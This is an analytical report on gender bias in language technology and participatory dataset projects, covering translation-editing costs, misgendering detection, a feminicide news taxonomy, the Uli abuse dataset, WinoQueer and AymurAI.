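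This allocational harm has a financial cost, which most studies of translation only assume. But every sentence in the study mentioned somebody whose gender had to be translated, as in a CV or biography, so the gap would be smaller in most documents. The participants were also correcting sentences about strangers, so the study doesn't measure how it feels to correct one's own biography.

Savoldi and colleagues then compared the extra editing for each sentence with an automatic bias score, which measures how much more closely the translation matches a reference in one gender than in the other. The correlation was only −0.19, so the score accounted for less than 4% of the variation in effort. An average over many sentences might do better, but a developer who used this score to find the sentences that create the most work for women would often pick the wrong ones.

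### What people want done about misgendering

A benchmark can also measure something that users don't want a system to do. For *MisgenderMender*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) surveyed 33 US adults who were not cisgender or had changed the gendered words they use for themselves. They recruited respondents through Queer in AI, the International Society of Non-binary Scientists and social media. Most respondents had been misgendered on social media, and about a quarter had been misgendered in AI-generated text.

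More than three-quarters of participants wanted software to detect misgendering automatically, but they disagreed about whether it should also correct the text. About two-thirds wanted automatic correction in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half wanted it on social media. Some objected that editing other people's posts would restrict free speech. Others feared it would make hostile people look like allies, and a few wanted to see the original words and judge for themselves.

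In the researchers' test, GPT-4 corrected the misgendering in 97% of its edits to AI-generated text. This result does not resolve the disagreement over whether to edit posts at all. The software would also need a record of each person's name, gender and pronouns, and respondents worried that someone could use it to out or target them.

Recording one set of pronouns per person would not be enough, because preferences can change with the audience. Respondents described using neopronouns among LGBTQ+ people and "they" elsewhere, or wanting corrections in academic citations but not in job applications. Most benchmarks fix the correct pronouns in advance, so they can't test whether a system respects a choice that depends on who is reading.

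## Participatory dataset projects: what happened when communities shaped the data

Most of the people in these interviews and surveys were reacting to existing software. In a participatory dataset project, people help make the data, so they can object to a category before anyone trains a model on it. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe one such project in unusual detail. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries helped them build a labelled dataset of news reports on feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender.

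### Labelling news about feminicide

Five of the six researchers had worked together for years in Data Against Feminicide, a project that supports activists who keep records of these killings. The activists rely heavily on news reports, especially where the state neglects to collect data. The project had already produced two AI tools that help them sort through the news and record cases. In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, an earlier paper on supporting this work, Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022) objected that most fairness research tries to repair existing systems, and argued for using feminist and participatory methods from the start.

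Many news reports add to the problem by blaming the victim or presenting each killing as an isolated event. Gao and colleagues wondered whether software could point out such passages to journalists and editors. The software would need labelled examples of good and bad reporting, but existing guidelines disagree about which is which. For example, some newsrooms print a victim's name to honour her memory, while Korean media usually withhold it to protect her privacy and her family's. Naming the dead is taboo for the Apache and some Aboriginal Australian peoples.

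The team drafted a taxonomy of good and bad practices from these guidelines and one member's research. The good practices included active verbs that show the killer's responsibility ("he killed his wife") and hotline numbers for victims of violence. The bad ones included sensational language, victim blaming, and testimony that excuses the crime, such as a neighbour's remark that the killer was a good father. The team wrote the taxonomy in English, translated it into Spanish and Portuguese, and presented it to participants as a starting point.

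| Stage | People | What they did | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trilingual workshop, December 2024 | 50 | Labelled one to three articles each and criticised the draft list, in groups of 5 to 10 | None |
| Spanish workshop, May 2025 | 31 | Brought articles from their own regions, revised the list in groups of 3 to 5, discussed possible tools | $60, or $100 for leading a group |
| English workshop, July 2025 | 14 | The same | The same |
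| Labelling from home | 28 (18 in Spanish, 10 in English) | Labelled 1 to 60 articles each, 15.5 on average | $40, plus $50 to $150 for those who labelled five or more |

(The paper also gives the attendance at the Spanish workshop as 30.)

The last stage produced about 434 completed sets of labels. The number of different articles is lower if several people labelled the same ones.

### How "passionate outburst" became *crimen pasional*

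The draft list gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In the Spanish version, this became *crimen pasional*, or "crime of passion", a phrase people have long used to excuse men who kill women. An annotator who followed the Spanish example could therefore have labelled an excuse for murder as sensational language, although the list had a separate category for excuses.

Better translation would have fixed that example, but participants also disagreed about what good reporting is. Some thought an article should give the exact location of a crime and others did not, partly because countries document crimes differently. If the organisers had settled such questions by a vote, the Spanish speakers could have outvoted everyone else, because they made up 60% of the participants, while 32% spoke English and 8% Portuguese.

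Gao and colleagues gave up on a single worldwide taxonomy and held each of the next workshops in a single language. Their new aim was what they call a tactical consensus, an agreement negotiated by participants for one context and definite enough for software to use. Participants can accept its categories and still expect another country to need different ones, and they can disagree about whether an article fits a category.

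Two discussions from the Spanish workshop show how such an agreement comes about. A group from Mexico read a report on the killing of a woman who worked as an escort. They noticed that the article kept lowering her standing while raising her killer's, calling him first a "client" and then a *banquero*, a word that suggests a powerful banker. The draft list covered how a report treats the victim, so the group asked for categories on how it treats the perpetrator.

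The Caribbean group discussed a Cuban article about a man who killed a young woman with "several machete blows". One participant had marked the phrase as sensationalism. Another pointed out that reporters tend to dwell on machetes in poor districts in a way they don't with guns, which adds to the stigma of living there. The first participant then proposed widening the definition of "othering", the category for language that marks people as foreign or inferior, to include such details.

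Most participants in the English workshop spoke English as a second language, and they lived in places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya. They compared terms like "honour killing" and "dowry death". In the Spanish group's discussions, these terms mattered less than the legal definitions of feminicide in Latin America. A participant from Egypt warned that English-language reports there are usually more progressive than Arabic ones, and are often written by younger journalists for Western readers. Such warnings are useful to anyone collecting these articles, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to turn them into a shared list.

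The organisers attribute the Spanish group's easier agreement to common history and culture in Latin America. Group size may also have helped. The Spanish workshop had 31 people, enough to form a room for Mexico alone, while the English workshop's 14 people were split into rooms of three to five that each covered roughly a continent. The English workshop's European room did refine the taxonomy. Its members wanted to distinguish lurid wording from excessive detail, because one of them had used details of stalking and threats in a news report to reconstruct a pattern of coercive control. To separate the effect of culture from that of group size, the team would need to run a small Spanish workshop with people from many countries, or a large English one with people from a single region.

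### Payment and care for annotators

The organisers did not pay participants in the first workshop, for which 113 people had registered. They paid at later stages because unpaid work would have favoured people who could afford to work for free and relied on activists' habit of self-sacrifice. They wanted pay for labelling at home to recognise effort without simply rewarding volume. Someone who labelled five articles received $90 ($18 per article), while someone who labelled 60 received at most $190 (about $3 per article). If each article took 20 minutes, the first person earned $54 an hour and the second at most $9.50.

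The scheme is generous to people who could manage only a few distressing articles, but it pays the most committed annotators the least per article. An hourly rate, like the $20 in the TIDEs transphobia project, avoids this, although organisers then have to track people's hours or trust their reports. Gao and colleagues considered asking participants how to divide the money, but decided against it because university budgets and payment rules meant there was little participants could change. Those rules also delayed some payments and meant researchers had to advance the money. Most feedback about payment was positive, but Gao and colleagues note that people with complaints may have kept quiet.

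Reading about murdered women is hard on annotators. The first workshop closed with a breathing exercise and a moment to honour victims and survivors. While annotators labelled at home, the team ran a group chat and a weekly video call. Some people joined the calls to discuss an article, and others to talk about their own lives. One group leader described the workshop rooms as "having fun but together being outraged". Before hiring annotators for TIDEs, Lameiro and colleagues met each one to explain how the work might affect them. They also encouraged annotators to take breaks and spread the labelling over several sessions.

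Participants in the feminicide project valued each other's company, and one wrote that the weekly conversations had been "profoundly enriching". The feedback survey asked about people's motives, what they found valuable or difficult, and how the team should pay and credit them. Their answers can show that they liked the arrangements, but not that the arrangements reduced distress. Testing that would require a comparison with annotators who read the same articles alone, and withholding support from some annotators would be hard to justify.

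### Whether to use AI at all

In the later workshops, participants thought up many tools, with and without AI, for different stages of producing and reading the news. They then imagined a journalist using AI to revise an article, and wrote down their fears, concerns, hopes and strategies. They worried that AI would make stories alike, take the "humanism" out of writing and invent facts. One participant hoped that making the data and a prototype would teach people to read coverage critically, so that "the AI system itself may ultimately be unnecessary".

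The group did not reject AI, and Gao and colleagues left the question open. They had begun with some enthusiasm for what AI could contribute, but came to see its development mainly as an occasion to think about news coverage. When they published, they were still testing technical approaches on the dataset and had no model results. The taxonomy may be useful without a model. A newspaper could give it to editors as a checklist and see whether its coverage changed, which would cost much less than building software.

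### Uli and abuse in three Indian languages

Other projects produced a working model. In *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) collected tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English for Uli, a browser tool that hides abusive posts from the person who installs it. They first interviewed more than 30 activists and researchers in South Asia, who did not mind if Uli hid too much because it would affect only its user's screen.

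This led to a broad definition of abuse, which includes "general backlash against feminist principles". A woman who receives hundreds of such posts may reasonably want them off her screen. If a platform used the same definition to delete posts for everyone, it would suppress political argument. Arora and colleagues don't use the term "tactical consensus", but the definition is a good example of one because it makes sense for a personal filter and would be hard to defend elsewhere.

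Sixteen activists and researchers stayed to the end of the labelling, all of them on the LGBTQIA+ spectrum and at least a third from Muslim or Dalit backgrounds. (Dalits are the people at the bottom of the Hindu caste order.) In practice rounds, pairs labelled a hundred posts each, discussed their differences, and found that they were imagining different recipients. The team therefore split the question "Is this gendered abuse?" into two, one for posts aimed at a woman or LGBTQ person and one for all other posts.

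The split only partly worked. A post that is gendered abuse whoever receives it should also be gendered abuse when a woman receives it. But the published counts for each annotator add up to 1,035 cases of "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, compared with 5,956 of the reverse. Two annotators account for 62% of the 1,035 contradictory answers. The paper's explanations of the two questions appear to be swapped. If the annotators' instructions had the same error, that would explain why some people answered this way.

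| Language | Posts | Posts with only one annotator | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Best model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,638 | 79% | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Hindi | 7,714 | 79% | 0.31 to 0.50 | 0.73 to 0.81 |
| Tamil | 7,914 | 81% | 0.41 to 0.72 | 0.82 to 0.90 |

(The ranges cover the two questions about gendered abuse and a third about explicit or aggressive language.)

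Arora and colleagues published every annotator's labels to preserve disagreement, but about four-fifths of the posts have only one annotator, so those posts can't show any disagreement. For budget reasons, they had planned for three annotators on only a fifth of the posts. The same number of English labels, about 10,400 per question, would have covered some 3,450 posts with three annotators each. The dataset would have been smaller but would have better recorded different points of view.

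### WinoQueer and text by queer people

*WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) tests language models for statements they should avoid, based on a survey of 295 LGBTQ+ adults about stereotypes that had harmed them. The researchers read the free-text answers and extracted 182 accusations, such as that queer people are sinful. They combined these with names, pronouns, identities and 11 sentence patterns into 45,540 pairs like "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful".

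To compare the two sentences in a pair, the researchers added up the model's log-probabilities for the words they have in common:

score(sentence) = Σ log P(shared word | its context)

For most models, the context is the words before the shared word, and for BERT and similar models it is the rest of the sentence. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model scores the sentence about queer people higher, so an even split would be 50. Twenty models averaged 66.5, which means they scored that sentence higher about twice as often as the other one.

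The team then trained 16 of the models further, once on about four million sentences of news about LGBTQ+ issues and once on a similar amount of text from Twitter. *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), an earlier paper on the project, had predicted that text written by queer people about themselves would work better than mainstream news about them. This prediction makes the case for community data falsifiable. The last two columns of the table are recalculated from each model's published scores.

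| Training of the 16 models | Average score | Average distance from 50 | Models below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Further trained on news | 57.2 | 9.2 | 4 |
| Further trained on tweets | 49.5 | 7.5 | 8 |

The average of 49.5 for tweets is close to the ideal of 50 only because half of the models fell below 50 and offset the others. One version of GPT-2 fell to 37, meaning it was now more likely to attach the insults to straight or cisgender people. Measured by distance from 50, tweets did better than news by less than two points. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined what a score below 50 means in practice.

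The comparison also can't isolate the effect of who wrote the text. The researchers collected tweets by searching for hashtags rather than asking queer people to donate them. Many of the hashtags came from campaigns against anti-trans laws, so some writers were probably allies and some tweets were spam. Tweets are also shorter and more personal than news reports, and any of these differences could have changed the score. Training another set of models on unrelated tweets would have shown how much of the change came from the medium. All 20 models date from 2022 or earlier, so the experiment is now mainly useful as a design to repeat.

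### AymurAI and court rulings

AymurAI has the clearest practical use of these projects. The Argentine organisation DataGénero developed it with a criminal court in Buenos Aires, because public records often lacked basic facts about gender-based violence, including the victim's gender. The software finds such details in court rulings and puts them into an anonymised database. According to the A+ Alliance, a network that promotes feminist AI, court staff check the results before publication.

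KTH's *When data makes a difference* (2025) reports that several Argentine criminal courts and the prosecutor's office in Costa Rica were using the software by May 2025. It runs without an internet connection, so rulings never leave the building, and it does not use a large language model. An atlas from the University of Oxford lists it among the tools that Argentine courts are rolling out. The Buenos Aires judiciary's instructions for the software, JusBaires' *Manual de uso AymurAI V2.0* (2026), were last updated in August 2026.

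A published version of the model, trained on 1,200 rulings from one court, found dates almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.99. It scored 0.67 for gender and only 0.54 for gender-based violence, which the project exists to document, so the staff's checks are essential. According to AymurAI's documentation, the model may not work in countries with other laws or customs, which makes results from Costa Rica particularly worth publishing.

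Court staff shaped this tool because they are its users. The women whose cases fill the rulings had no comparable role, and the database keeps the judges' decisions about which cases count as gender-based violence. If a judge treated a beating as an ordinary assault, the database would repeat that mistake even if it copied the ruling perfectly. Activists can still use the figures to challenge the courts, which was harder before anyone had collected them.

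### Shared politics and missing comparisons

Nearly everyone who helped build the feminicide dataset was already sympathetic to its aims. The organisers recruited through their own network of activists and through journalists' groups, and everyone who answered the feedback survey said that learning about feminist AI was a main reason they joined. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that shared feminist commitments reduced friction. Allies can reach a tactical consensus much more easily than, say, activists and crime reporters who consider the exact address newsworthy.

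How much this matters depends on who will use the result. Uli's users choose to install it, so a definition that only feminists accept may serve them well. The feminicide project aims to change how newspapers write, so editors who don't share its politics will have to accept its categories or at least see their point. Some journalists took part, and one participant found them helpful because they could say when an objectionable sentence was standard newsroom practice. Inviting sceptical editors would test the taxonomy harder, but it might make the workshops a worse place for people to talk about violence they have experienced.

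These projects also seldom show what would have happened without participation. One group leader recalled participants finding "six other things" wrong with an article that the organisers had already labelled. This is good evidence that fresh, knowledgeable readers notice more, but a second group of researchers might also have found some of the six. Arora and colleagues cite a more direct 2016 comparison by Zeerak Waseem, in which systems trained on labels from feminist activists outperformed those trained on labels from amateurs. This result supports hiring people who know the subject, but the study involved no workshops, so it doesn't show that joint discussion adds anything.

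To test the workshops, researchers could give the same articles to three groups: crowdworkers with the draft taxonomy, activists working alone with it, and activists who first revise it together. Editors and bereaved relatives from outside the groups could then judge which labels would help them improve an article. If the two activist groups did equally well, any advantage over the crowdworkers would come from expertise rather than discussion. The workshops might still be worth holding for what people learn there, since everyone in the feedback survey agreed that they had gained knowledge relevant to their own work.

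### The charge of token participation

Critics have long suspected that organisers invite participation to look democratic while keeping every decision for themselves. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked public participation on a ladder and classed informing or consulting people as tokenism. Researchers now call such tokenism in AI "participation-washing". The danger is greatest when the organiser is a large company, because it controls the model, the money and what happens after the workshop.

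One way to examine the charge is to look at what participants could change.

| Project | What participants contributed | What stayed with the researchers | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminicide news | Articles, labels, new categories, ideas for tools | Combining the proposals, rates of pay | Names in the acknowledgements |
| Uli | Slurs to search for, ideas about abuse, labels | Choice of posts, final wording of the questions | Co-authors, except one who asked for anonymity |
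| WinoQueer | Accounts of harmful stereotypes | Choice of accusations, sentences and scoring | Anonymous |

WinoQueer is closest to consultation, since respondents answered one survey and the researchers did the remaining work. Some of the researchers are queer, so the project has more than an outsider's view, but respondents had no say in how their answers became a test. In the feminicide project, participants' objections led the organisers to drop the worldwide taxonomy, add images to the labelling and reconsider the need for AI. These were real changes to the plan, though the researchers kept control of the budget.

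Gao and colleagues also argue that more participation is not always better. Of the 45 people in the Spanish and English workshops, only 28 went on to label articles, and a survivor of violence may have good reasons not to. The researchers recommend letting people choose among tasks with different demands, from attending one discussion to helping shape the dataset's future use. This is sensible as long as the choice is real, but an organiser could misuse it to explain away the departure of people who left because nobody listened to them.

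*Towards participatory speech dataset curation* goes further by suggesting that participation start before a project exists. Its framework for a dataset of queer speech has four phases. First, a community decides whom the project should serve and who might be missing. It then decides what kind of speech to collect, how the data may be used and how to store it. Next, members agree on how people can take part and how to credit them. Finally, each speaker makes decisions about their own recordings, including whether to withdraw them. The phases can repeat, because the choice of language or topic may bring in a different community.

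The paper only proposes a framework, and nobody has yet used it to record a dataset. Its closest precedent is StammerTalk, a project on Chinese stuttered speech begun by AI researchers who stutter. Specialists in speech disorders usually recommend strict security for such recordings, but the StammerTalk community wanted to publish theirs. In a later survey, both researchers and speakers said the work had made them feel empowered, although the core team had designed the project without the speakers. Queer speakers might well choose to keep their recordings private, since a public recording can out them, and the framework would leave that choice to them.

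### Hundreds of articles against trillions of words

Modern training data is so large that even excellent participation may seem pointless. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. If the 434 sets of feminicide labels each covered a different 500-word article, the dataset would contain 217,000 words, about one word for every 50 million that Meta used. At 15.5 articles per person, the organisers would need around 14 million annotators to supply 1% of Llama 3's training text.

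Gao and colleagues answer that the pressure for scale is part of what they oppose. Separate workshops for each language doubled the organisers' work, and they were still unsure whether they could manage a second one in Portuguese. Gao and colleagues say a task they could have outsourced in a week may instead take months of care. This is a fair defence of working slowly, but it doesn't show that the result will affect any model. A better answer is that developers also need data for jobs that don't require trillions of words.

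Evaluation is the clearest case. If a model is right about half of 434 articles, the margin of error for its accuracy is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 434) = 0.047

or slightly less than five percentage points. The amount of text the model trained on does not appear in the formula, so the same test works for a small model and an enormous one. Generating more sentences from the same material helps less than it seems to. WinoQueer's 45,540 pairs still contain only 182 different accusations, and if the survey missed an important stereotype, no number of extra names and pronouns will add it.

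Tuning a classifier takes more data, but the Uli and TIDEs teams managed with thousands of labelled posts. Their scores may not carry over to ordinary use, because both teams deliberately collected text with a high proportion of abuse. If 1% of the posts a person sees are abusive, a filter that catches 80% of those but also hides 5% of the harmless ones will hide 80 abusive posts and 495 harmless ones out of every 10,000. Only about one hidden post in seven would be abusive. Uli's interviewees were willing to lose some harmless posts, but perhaps not six for every abusive one. A developer should measure this ratio on an ordinary feed before using the filter, especially to clean a large collection of training text.

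Small groups can also write definitions, and the number of labelled items hardly matters for that work. In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) used surveys and focus groups with trans and non-binary people to draw up a taxonomy of harmful responses from language models and suggest ways to evaluate them. A company can put such definitions into its instructions to annotators or into a prompt. If the feminicide taxonomy works as a prompt, a newspaper could use it with an existing model and would need the labelled articles only to check the results.

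Definitions are also easy to take out of context. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection in Indic Languages* (2024) describes a competition to predict the labels in the Uli data. A high score means agreement with activists who were designing a personal filter, so it is a poor reason to adopt the winning system for a whole platform. The competition paper also numbers the two questions about gendered abuse in the opposite order from the dataset paper, so anyone who uses both without checking could train a model to answer the wrong question.
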